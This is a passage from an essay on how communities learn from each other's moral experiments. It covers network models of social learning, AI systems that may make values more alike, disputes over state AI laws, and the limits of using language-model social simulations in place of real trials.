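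Whether sparse or dense networks do better also depends on how people copy. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) showed in simulations that sparse networks do better when people copy the most successful person they can see, and dense ones do better when people copy what most of their contacts do. At first only one person has a new solution, so people who follow the majority don't all adopt it at once, and variety lasts longer even in a dense network.

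People can also learn from others without copying them. In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) simulated groups of 16 members with different skills. Members could adopt a neighbour's solution or collaborate by asking what improvements the neighbour could see from their own position. A sparse network did better when members only copied, but the complete network did better when they always collaborated.

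Gaus's two teams, which sorted the same five options differently, show why collaboration can help. If the first team had asked the second what to try next, the second would have suggested the option the first never reached on its own. Similarly, a town that wants to reform its prison could ask Quakers from the next town what they would change, without adopting the Quakers' whole system.

In these simulations, groups that collaborated without copying found the best solutions, but many of their members were left with poor ones. In groups that only copied, the average member did better than someone working alone, but in a complete network the group's best solution was worse than the best its members would have found without communicating. Akçakır and colleagues found that well-connected groups could get most of both benefits by collaborating first and copying later.

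### Slowness, locality and independence

The models and experiments often fail to separate three things that could protect a group from premature convergence: *slowness* (results arrive late), *locality* (each community hears from only a few others), and *independence* (communities try different things and judge the results for themselves). Zollman's ring has all three, but they can be separated.

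Suppose in the mediation example that all six communities hear the pioneer's report a year late. The delay helps only if the other five run their own trials before the report arrives. If they spend the year waiting, they will all still give up, just a year later. If they try mediation themselves and each has six successes in ten, the combined results will raise everyone's credence to about 0.97 despite the pioneer's bad luck.

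Local spread doesn't guarantee independence either. Six remote villages may have no contact with one another but all ask the same bishop for advice, and then one mistake by the bishop misleads all six. They may also make the same choice because they started with the same beliefs, much as some of the isolated pairs in the medicine game happened to take the same path.

Independence can help even when everyone hears everything at once. Suppose the six communities agree to try mediation on ten quarrels each before any of them gives up, and then to pool all sixty results. The chance that they wrongly abandon it falls from 17 per cent to between 4 and 5 per cent. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. They recommend remedies of this kind, such as requiring a minimum amount of data before anyone draws a conclusion, or having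 some people keep testing the less promising option.

Independence matters even more when communities can see what others chose but not how it turned out. *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a 2025 review by Zollman, describes how this can produce an *information cascade*. Suppose communities decide one after another whether to adopt a custom, and each has some private evidence that points the right way 60 per cent of the time. If the first two make the same choice, the third should copy them even if its own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Its choice then reveals nothing about its own evidence, so the fourth and all later communities are in the same position.

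The chance that such a cascade settles on the wrong custom is about 31 per cent, however many communities there are. If 101 communities had instead revealed their evidence and followed the majority, they would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. Laboratory versions with human players broadly confirm that groups waste information in this way. Some players follow their own evidence when a rational calculator would follow the crowd, which helps the players after them, and Mill's eccentrics could help their neighbours in the same way.

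So slow and local spread seems to help mainly by keeping communities' experiments independent, but it also delays good results from reaching other places. The delay may still be worthwhile where people can't resist copying, as most of Brackbill and Centola's connected data scientists couldn't. Communities that can keep an agreement have ways to stay independent with less delay. For instance, several states could each commit to a different version of a reform for ten years and publish their results throughout.

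### Where moral learning differs from slot machines

Moral trials often have no agreed measure of success, unlike a slot machine, whose payouts everyone can see. Suppose two communities examine the same ten mediated quarrels. One counts a success whenever the quarrel ended, and finds six. The other counts two of those six as failures, because a poor family gave in out of fear of a rich one, and finds four. Both began with a credence of 0.6, but the first now has a credence of 0.77 and the second 0.4. More contact won't bring their credences closer, because they already have the same information.

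Zollman's review covers models in which people place less trust in those who disagree with them. In these models, society tends to split into camps that trust their own members and ignore everyone else. Each camp may then agree too early, even though society as a whole does not. American states that copy only states run by the same party could be an example.

The bandit model also assumes that people know how well the old option works. Zollman admits that this is questionable, and it is especially doubtful for customs such as men's rule over women, if Mill was right that no society had tried anything else. If the judges in the mediation example really end only 30 per cent of quarrels, the pioneer's four successes in ten were an improvement, and everyone was wrong to treat them as a failure.

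The results of a moral trial often come late, whereas a slot machine pays out at once. Suppose one community adopts a way of raising children that takes 20 years to show its effects. If the number of communities using it doubles every four years, 32 will have adopted it by the time the first results arrive. If the number doubles only every 20 years, two will have. Slower spread helps even if nobody uses the time to run another trial, because fewer children live under an untested practice and more communities remain for comparison.

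But slow spread does harm when the reform is good. Every year that emancipation took to spread was another year of slavery for the people it had not yet reached.

Finally, people who report a moral trial's results may have an interest in them. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner extended Zollman's type of model to include learners who try only to persuade others of their own view. Rosenstock and colleagues report that connected groups did better in that version. Suppose one of the six communities is run by judges who would lose work to mediators, and it always reports four successes in ten, while the others honestly report six. A neighbour in the ring that counts its own trial and hears from one honest and one dishonest community sees two more successes than failures each round. If it heard from all five others, it would see eight more.

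In real societies, people with a stake in the outcome can also decide who hears from whom. Southern slaveholders kept Helper's book from their neighbours, which left those neighbours poorly connected to the North and protected slavery from the evidence against it. Cutting links may help a new practice get a fair trial, but only if the people who cut them don't have a stake in the old one.

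## Can differences between communities survive fast AI-driven change?

For most of history, people and news travelled slowly, so a new practice had time for a fair trial without anyone having to cut links between communities. AI could remove much of that delay. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in 2025 that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less. That progress would bring new ways of working, teaching and raising children, and a single software update can spread a new practice to every country within days.

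### Twenty years for results, three for adoption

Whether communities can still learn from each other's trials depends on how long an option takes to show its effects (the *result time*) and how long it takes until nearly everyone has adopted it (the *adoption time*). If the adoption time is shorter, few communities without the option will be left for comparison when the results arrive.

Suppose 50 communities can let AI companions help raise children from infancy, and the effects on the children's characters take 20 years to show. If 45 communities adopt the companions within three years, five are left for comparison, fewer than if adoption had spread more slowly.

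The remaining five communities are also a poor comparison because they are the ones that refused the companions. Suppose they are devout farming communities where 8 per cent of young adults were depressed even before the companions arrived, compared with 12 per cent in the communities that adopted them. Even if the companions have no effect on depression, researchers will still find this gap afterwards and may blame the companions for it. They can avoid this mistake by comparing how much each group has changed, but only if both groups would have changed equally without the companions, which is unlikely over 20 years of upheaval.

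AI will probably shorten the time it takes communities to adopt a practice more than the time it takes to see its results, at least for practices whose effects unfold over a human life. If children are raised with AI companions, for example, the full effects can't be seen until those children grow up. Even if the results are clear after 20 years, they may be hard to act on, because parents who grew up with companions may not know how to raise children without them.

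### One adviser for fifty communities

Communities could lose their independence even if they never rushed to adopt anything. If their members all take advice from the same few AI systems, we may learn little more from fifty trials than from one, as with the remote villages that all asked the same bishop.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems give similar advice in very different places. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas, on matters such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, to three leading systems on behalf of imaginary users from ten countries. On a five-point scale, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than surveys of local values would predict. Japan was the only exception, because the systems treated Japanese users as more group-minded than they are.

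A national average is an imperfect standard for judging advice. A woman who asks an AI about her arranged marriage may be asking because she disagrees with her neighbours. But if AI gives similar advice everywhere to people who are unhappy with local customs, those customs will tend to change in the same direction.

This matters only if people follow the advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT's advice, with or without an argument, influenced people's judgments about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Someone persuaded by an argument may have learned something, but someone who follows advice given without one might have followed the opposite advice too, so their agreement is little evidence that the advice was good.

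### The Lock-in Hypothesis

AI systems also learn from the people they advise. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this can trap both in a false belief. In its model, one AI adviser and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person repeatedly takes rough measurements, tells the AI their current belief, and receives a summary of everyone's beliefs. People treat the summary as independent evidence, although it includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice.

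Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's confidence in full, and 0 means ignoring it. Confidence that the AI passes on to people comes back to it multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is below 1, the echo fades and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. With 100 people and weights of 0.05 and 0.1, for example, the product is 0.5. If the AI's weight rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the product becomes 2. Above 1, the echo grows faster than the evidence, and the group becomes more and more certain of a wrong answer.

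The model leaves out some protections that real groups have. People may trust a source less when it represents a larger crowd, and both people and AI systems can check facts elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents, who discussed topics such as population decline and consulted an "authority" whose only information was the agents' opinions. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme. But the agents and the authority all ran on the same small model, so the simulation shows that such a loop is possible but gives little evidence about how people would behave.

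The researchers looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with general ideas branching into specific ones. They were most interested in the 2.5 per cent of concepts that concerned morality, politics or religion. Their main measure was

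diversity = 1 − log(average of T ÷ B) ÷ log T

where T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B is the number in the smallest branch that contains both of two randomly chosen concepts. Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If no pair has anything in common short of the whole tree, B equals T and diversity is 1. If every pair falls within a branch of 1,000 concepts, diversity is 0.5. If all the concepts are identical, it is 0.

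Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts in users' messages fell among people talking to GPT-4 but rose among those talking to GPT-3.5. On each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, the trend in diversity bent downwards. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend suggests that the update contributed. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, six measures of diversity all fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

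A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. It may refuse more requests or attract people with different tasks, and either could change what people write. Qiu and colleagues aren't certain why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments. Messages to a chatbot are also an indirect guide to values, since most are requests for help.

Giving each community its own AI would replace one large loop with many small ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that small groups can get stuck too. But separate groups would probably get stuck on different errors, so they would at least have something to learn from each other.

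### Do people's ideas become more alike?

Many researchers have asked whether language models make ideas more uniform, and their answers conflict. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors involving time, nearly all the answers fell into two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined responses that the original researchers had collected from 43 models. About 90 per cent used the river comparison, 3 per cent used weaving, and the rest used many rarer ones. They also objected that the original paper had compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to look different. Even answers that expressed different ideas counted as "similar" 20 to 32 per cent of the time. The original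 answers counted as similar two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but nobody had measured how alike people's answers would be. Different prompts also made the models' answers more varied.

Communities seeking advice would be worse off with one dominant answer than with two. If 50 towns each asked for a single idea and 90 per cent of the answers were the same, about 45 towns would start with the same idea. They could get the rarer ideas only if they thought to ask for them.

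Experiments with people also have mixed results. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that writers who received ideas from AI wrote better stories, but the stories were more alike. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports a modified version of the experiment in which the ideas came from AI personas with varied characters, and the stories did not become more alike. The modified experiment had only 97 participants, but its small size doesn't explain the difference. For writers given one idea, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.5 points in similarity to a rise of 0.5, which excludes the rise of 0.9 that Doshi and Hauser found. That rise was small compared with the score of about 90 for stories by unaided writers.

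How people use AI also seems to matter. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) tested three arrangements and found that people's ideas became less diverse in two of them, when the model led the exchange and when it made suggestions. People may accept less variety because AI's ideas are good. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI's product ideas were less diverse than people's but seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth.

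People can write in similar ways and still have different ideas. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) warns that language models may standardise reasoning as well as style. But according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Sourati and others analysed 880,000 texts and found that the writing had become more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

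Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found a similar pattern in 61,565 programs submitted to 285 coding contests since 2019. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the programs became more alike in details such as variable names, but the variety of methods did not clearly change. Programmers often choose an arbitrary number to make random calculations repeatable, and many choose 42, a joke from a comic novel. Among programs with such a number, the share using 42 rose from about 42 per cent at ChatGPT's release to 92 per cent by May 2026.

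Burtch attributes this to people still choosing their methods but leaving details like the number to AI. The contests reward people for standing out, which may have helped keep the methods varied. But the contrast between methods and details is not perfect, because methods were slightly more similar in contests with more AI use on one of two measures.

If Burtch is right, moral diversity depends on which decisions people delegate to AI. A town council that has debated a curfew can ask AI to draft the rule and still have its own policy. A council that asks AI what to do about rowdy teenagers may get the same answer as every other council. People may also delegate moral choices without noticing, for instance when they ask for a "fair" chore rota without saying what they think is fair.

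### Assistants that hold on to old values

AI could also slow moral change down. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled people whose personal assistants learn their values and then pull them back towards the values they used to have. Experience pulls people the other way, towards the values that suit current conditions. If conditions keep changing at a steady rate, people's values lag behind by

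lag in steps = (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of the person, and w is how fast the person learns from experience. With the paper's usual settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps. It would be 20 if the assistant had no pull. If the assistant updated its picture five times as fast, the lag would fall from 40 steps to 24.

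Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant should weaken its pull when a person's values no longer suit the conditions. But the assistant would then have to know which values do suit the conditions, which is what communities run moral trials to find out. In the model, faster change is also always better, because experience always points people in the right direction. But when results take 20 years, those who adapt quickly may only be following fashion, and some stubbornness could preserve the alternatives, as it did among Zollman's simulated scientists.

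The model also describes how groups become alike. Suppose the best value for one person is +1 and for another −1, because they live in different conditions. If each is pulled as strongly by the other as by their own experience, they settle at +1/3 and −1/3. As the social pull grows, both approach 0, which suits neither. Tomašev and colleagues call this *normative mode collapse*. Personal assistants don't cause it in this example, because they eventually come to match their users. But if a developer builds the same values into every assistant, those values pull all groups towards one point, even when the groups have little influence on each other.

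### Local AI, open exploration or faster learning

One response is to let communities shape their own AI. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics under ideal conditions for discussion. They see society as a patchwork quilt, in which courts, conventions and habits of compromise hold together groups that will keep disagreeing. A developer could provide a general model with basic safety limits, and communities could adapt it to their own norms. Users, app makers, platforms and regulators would share authority over how it behaves.

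This would protect independence better than a single adviser for everyone, though errors in the general model could still reach every community. Who speaks for a community would also matter. An AI that has learned a village's norms from its elders may tell a young wife to obey her husband. Leibo and colleagues would let wider society set limits on local norms, but people would have to agree on those limits. Their proposal is also mainly about living together peacefully, so it does more to preserve different ways of life than to explain how anyone would learn which are better.

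In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill warns of *value lock-in*, in which a society's values become very hard to revise, whether or not they are right. Whoever controlled advanced AI might be able to make their values last indefinitely. He thinks this would probably be a disaster even if the values were popular today, because earlier generations were confident that slavery and the subjection of women were right. To help people find better values, he recommends a "morally exploratory world" with many cultures and political systems, free speech and fairly free migration, so that views spread through argument and people's choices instead of conquest.

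MacAskill recognises a paradox in this proposal. To keep exploration open, the world would have to lock in some rules, such as a ban on conquest. Nozick's framework relied on a minimal state to enforce similar rules, but no world government exists to do this between countries. A country that is sure of its own values may also prefer to gain control of advanced AI first and impose those values on others.

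More optimistically, AI could shorten the time it takes to learn how a new practice turns out. AI interviewers could talk to every willing parent each month, in any language, and find out within a year if many were unhappy with it. On the kibbutz, mothers objected to communal sleeping for decades before psychologists measured its effects on infants.

AI could also make new communities cheaper to run. Suppose a self-governing town has fixed costs of $20 million a year for things like courts, records and schools, and each resident is willing to pay $2,000 a year. The town needs 10,000 residents to cover those costs. If AI did enough of the work to cut them to $1 million, the town would need only 500. A region of 100,000 people could then have 200 towns instead of ten. But if all 200 asked the same AI to write their rules, the extra towns might add few new ideas.

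Faster measurement has limits too. Mill was happy with his aim in life for about five years before his crisis, so monthly interviews during that time would have produced encouraging reports. Researchers can learn which early signs predict later results only by running some trials to the end. AI seems most likely to help with effects that appear quickly but are hard to notice, and less likely to help with effects that take a generation to appear.

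### Ways to keep a comparison

Communities could agree to adopt a practice in stages. Mexico did this in the late 1990s with Progresa, a programme that paid poor mothers to send their children to school. The government started in 320 randomly chosen villages out of 506 and added the rest about a year and a half later, so researchers could compare similar villages with and without the payments.

The 50 communities with AI companions could draw lots to form five groups of ten, with a new group starting every five years. The last group would be starting just as the first reached 20 years of results, so communities that refused them would no longer be the only comparison. But the 50 communities would wait a combined 500 years longer than if they all adopted at once.

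A staggered trial makes most sense for practices that people seriously doubt. Suppose each community gains one unit a year from a good practice and loses one from a bad one, and nobody would discover that a practice was bad without the trial. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the practice is good, the communities lose an average of 200 units by waiting. After year 20, they gain an average of 15 units a year from the lesson, because all 50 can drop the practice if it is bad, so they make up the loss in about 13 years. If the chance is 90 per cent, they lose 400 units by waiting and gain only 5 a year from the lesson, so making up the loss takes 80 years.

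Competition could break such an agreement. Suppose adopting AI throughout the economy lets communities grow by 10 per cent a year, while those that wait grow by 2 per cent. After 20 years, the adopters will be about four and a half times as rich as the others. Few voters would accept falling so far behind for the sake of an experiment, and a country that waited might also fear for its safety.

The adopters could instead pay a few protected communities to go without. If 45 equally large adopters covered the income shortfall of five protected communities, each adopter would pay less than 1 per cent of its income in the first year and about 9 per cent by the twentieth. But this would weaken the comparison, since people in the protected communities would increasingly live on subsidies.

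A more serious objection is that these experiments could withhold benefits from people. If AI doctors halved child deaths, nobody could justify keeping them out of five communities to improve the statistics. Medical researchers stop trials early when one treatment is clearly better, and moral trials would need a similar rule. A community could sometimes accept AI doctors and refuse AI companions, as the Amish accept some technologies and not others, but its children would still not have chosen to be part of the comparison.

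Expiry dates are less demanding. If a law lapses after a fixed period, its supporters have to argue for it again once there is some evidence. But legislators have to decide without the results if the law lapses too early, and people may have come to depend on it by the time it lapses if the period is much longer than the experiment needs. Legislators may also renew it out of habit.

People also need to be able to leave their community, and to leave their AI assistant. A Utah law that takes effect in July 2027 requires social media services to let users take their data to rivals, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A similar rule for AI would let people switch assistants without starting again. But if leaving a community is easy, a social experiment can end too soon. Kibbutzim kept some of their skilled members partly because those who left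 forfeited their share of the property. If residents can move to a richer town at any time, a community whose benefits take 20 years to appear may be empty before they do.

### The dispute over state AI laws

Americans are now arguing about whether states should be free to experiment with laws on AI itself. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and passed 131, according to a technology trade group cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That July, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome.

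In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws on how companies develop AI. The proposal would have let states keep general laws that protect children and consumers, and decide how their own agencies use AI (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). A bipartisan draft in June would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, with the freeze then expiring unless Congress renewed it (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The draft set a time limit on the ban rather than on the states' experiments. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year override, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

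Some experiments have ended before anyone could learn from them. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before its main requirements had taken effect. By then, the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both gone to court over it. The new law relies mainly on notices, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that it drops important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, Fiefia's bill to make large developers publish safety plans failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

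Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", but they are better laboratories for some AI laws than for others. If one state lets schools use AI tutors and its neighbour doesn't, researchers can compare their pupils. But a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. As with car emissions, a Californian rule on testing models would also affect people in Texas, so Texas couldn't serve as a comparison. States can still learn from each other whether companies can comply with such a law and how much it costs them. The White House's division between using AI and developing it partly matches this difference between laws that states can test by comparison and laws they can't. A law can still be worth having even if nobody can measure its effects by comparing states.

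Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, argues for one national standard. He points out that some states' laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do so. He also warns that small companies may withdraw from states with demanding rules. If they did, a strict state's results would be misleading, just as the results of a state's welfare policy are misleading when its payments draw in people from other states.

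The balance in Congress has since shifted towards the states. A narrower House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding requirements for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. After Democrats won both houses in November 2026, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, released an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The other sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

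A federal minimum would let states try stricter rules but not looser ones, so researchers could not measure its effect by comparing states with and without it. They would have to compare the United States with other countries or with its own past. That loss may be acceptable if the minimum prevents disasters, for the same reason that nobody needs a comparison community that permits slavery.

In early December 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group, did not expect one to be signed by then. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in Utah's next session.

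## Can simulated societies replace real ones?

Some practices take a generation to show their effects, and by then few communities may be left for comparison. A computer could simulate those 20 years in days. In a *social simulation*, computer agents, now often language models, behave as people might under a particular rule, and researchers record what happens. Researchers already run simulations of real policies. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports how simulated adults with different skills judged Canada's national AI strategy, and mentions another simulation in which more than 10,000 agents lived with a universal basic income. If such simulations were accurate enough, societies could learn which rules are good without anyone living under the bad ones.

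### Building a hundred communities

Researchers simulated societies long before language models existed, but they had to write the rules for each agent's behaviour by hand, such as "move away if most of your neighbours differ from you". A language model can instead generate an agent's behaviour from a description. In *Generative Agents* (2023), a well-known early example, agents lived in a virtual town called Smallville, remembered what happened to them and planned their days. In the evaluation, 100 people judged how believable the agents' interview answers were compared with answers from other versions of the agents and from a human writer. They did not judge whether the answers matched those of any real person.

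A simulation needs agents, a setting with rules, repeated interaction and a measured outcome. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) describes a small one with 100 imaginary social media users, each linked to about six others. Every day for 15 days, each agent reads the news, writes a post and updates its attitude to immigration. On a chosen day, the researchers introduce an event, such as a large protest in Dublin. They use a language model to score the posts and track how attitudes change.

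Suppose researchers want to know whether AI companions should help raise children from infancy. They might simulate a hundred communities like this:

1. They write profiles of 100 residents for each community, using census figures or interviews. They assume that a few pages of text capture whatever will decide how a person reacts.
2. They describe what the companions do, what they cost and what parents can do about them. They also have to decide how a companion affects a growing child, which is what the trial was supposed to find out. If they write that companions make children calmer, the simulated children will be calmer. If they leave it to the language model, they get the model's guess.
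3. Every simulated month, each agent reads a summary of recent events, talks to others and decides what to do. Over 20 years, the 10,000 agents make 2.4 million decisions. The researchers assume that agents change with age and experience as people do, and that small errors don't build up.
4. They run every community twice, once with companions and once without. No real trial offers such a good comparison, because the two versions start out identical.
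5. They ask the agents whether they would keep the companions. They assume that the agents answer as people would after living that life, and that this is the right question to ask.

A hundred simulated communities also provide less evidence than a hundred real ones, because they all run on the same model and share its mistakes. If the shared and separate errors are independent,

typical error of the average = √(shared error² + separate error² ÷ number of communities)

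If both kinds of error are typically 10 percentage points, one community's result will be off by about 14 points, and the average of a hundred communities' results will still be off by about 10. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should check how robust such results are before drawing conclusions. They could, for instance, repeat the simulation with several models and differently worded profiles. This would reveal mistakes specific to one model, but not mistakes that all the models learned from the same texts.

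### Agents built from interviews

An early attempt to match real people seemed very successful. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave a language model each transcript and told it to answer as that person would. In the 2024 version, the model reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

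That figure sounds better than it is, because many survey answers are easy to guess. The researchers have since revised the study and rerun it with Claude Opus 5.5, a model that Anthropic released in September 2026. The new results include some simple comparisons:

| Way of predicting a person's survey answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
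| Agent with a demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Someone who always chose the most common answer would be 75 per cent as accurate as the people themselves, so it is more informative to measure how much of the remaining gap the agents closed. Agents based on interviews closed half of it, and those based on interviews and other survey answers closed two-thirds. Agents with only a demographic profile, which are much cheaper to build, hardly improved on the most common answer.

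The agents were worse at predicting choices. The participants played five games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed agents were off by 0.29 on average, while a guess that everyone would make the average choice was off by 0.28. Park and colleagues also repeated five published experiments and found that these agents exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. The agents' survey answers also varied less than the real ones, with 70 per cent of the real spread when the agents had demographic profiles and 87 per cent when they had the fullest information.

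### Harder tests

Other researchers have tested agents on questions that the models were less likely to have seen. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with both the people and their "digital twins". On average, the twins' answers correlated only weakly with the real people's (about 0.20, where 1 would be perfect), so they were little help in predicting how one person's answers would differ from another's. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes.

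The twins did not make the same mistakes as people. They were more trusting of others and more willing to accept hiring by algorithm, and they tended to give the right answer when people didn't. They showed a strong *default effect*, the tendency to keep a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a new one designed to produce it. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the classic experiment's result from its training data.

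It may be more useful for a moral trial to predict how a whole group will divide than what each person will say. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 sets of questions, including moral dilemmas. They measured error by the share of answers that someone would have to move to make the prediction match reality. A model's score was roughly

100 × (1 − model's error ÷ error of assuming an even split)

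Suppose 80 per cent of people would divert a runaway train to save lives and 20 per cent would not. A guess of 50 per cent each is off by 30 percentage points. A model that predicts 62 and 38 is off by 18, which is 40 per cent less error, so it scores 40. The best model scored 40.8 on average. Models trained to follow instructions did better on questions where people mostly agreed and worse where they disagreed, which is a bad sign for predicting views on disputed moral rules. The models had the most trouble with religious and ideological groups.

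Newer models do better on similar tasks. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, given a few examples, misplaced about 3 per cent of answers on one set of new questions. But a low error rate can be easy to achieve. On another set, the researchers' own simulator misplaced 4.5 per cent, and a baseline that assumed every group answered like its country as a whole misplaced 5.6 per cent.

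Larger models may not fix every weakness equally fast. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, found that most predictions of opinions and behaviour improve quickly as models grow, but that progress is slower for groups that seldom appear in English text online and for forecasts of how people's answers will change. To test such forecasts, they used a study in which the same Americans were interviewed six times between 1986 and 2019, and asked models to predict the final answers from the earlier ones. A simulated moral trial depends on this kind of forecast, because its purpose is to learn how living under a rule changes people's minds.

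### Communities that look right from a distance

A simulated group can also behave like a real one on average even if its members don't behave like people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who had played a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, every player either cooperated with all their neighbours or defected. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and nobody earned anything from a defector. The researchers tried nine models and chose the one whose average was closest to the human average. Cooperation among its agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people.

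But the agents varied much less than people did. On a grid of 625 players, people cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. The agents averaged 29 per cent, with a standard deviation of 7. If both groups followed a bell curve, about 54 of the people would have cooperated in more than 60 per cent of rounds, and almost none of the agents would have. Moral change often starts with unusual people, so a simulation without them could miss reforms that a real community would make. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. Even if a simulation matches people's average behaviour, it may fail as soon as the rules of the game change if its agents make decisions differently.

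Simulated communities can also reach agreement for reasons unrelated to the rule they are testing. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) reports that agents' opinions drifted towards neutral on every topic, regardless of the model or network used. In Qiu and colleagues' simulation, agents drifted towards one extreme instead.

Researchers can correct such errors if they know the truth. In *Debiasing International Attitudes* (2025), agents meant to reproduce the trend in American attitudes to China were overwhelmingly negative, and the researchers needed special methods to bring them closer to the polls. Researchers have no polls to check against when they simulate a rule that no community has tried.

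Simulation did better in *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026), where agents followed changes in average opinion about Covid-19 and an election more closely than four older mathematical models did. The agents ran on Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, so its training data may have included information about how opinion on the pandemic had changed. Even so, agents that can follow the rises and falls in opinion are useful, because the older models missed most of them.

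### Changing a community's values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, studied what happens to an artificial community when its members' values change. Their community, CIVA, starts with 25 agents running on GPT-4o. Each day an agent can, for example, work in one of three factories, look for a better workplace, give resources away or attack someone. It also has to consume about one unit of resources to stay alive. A factory with *n* workers produces

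output = capacity ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3 × (n − 6)))

and divides it equally among them. With six workers it produces half its capacity, and with 12 about 86 per cent. The three capacities add up to 25, and output is always below capacity. Unless a merger of factories raises that total, they can't produce the 25 or so units a day that the original residents need, so the community starts with a built-in shortage.

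The researchers took ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and told some or all of the agents to hold one of them more strongly or to lack it. The population quickly collapsed when every agent lacked benevolence or concern for security, and it stayed small when every agent valued power or excitement. In some cases the outcome changed abruptly, such as when the share of agents lacking benevolence reached about a quarter.

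The main measure of success was how many agents survived over time, and other measures could lead to different conclusions. When more agents valued tradition, they cooperated more and shared resources more equally, but the population was slightly smaller. This could be seen as an improvement or a failure, depending on whether one cares more about fairness or growth.

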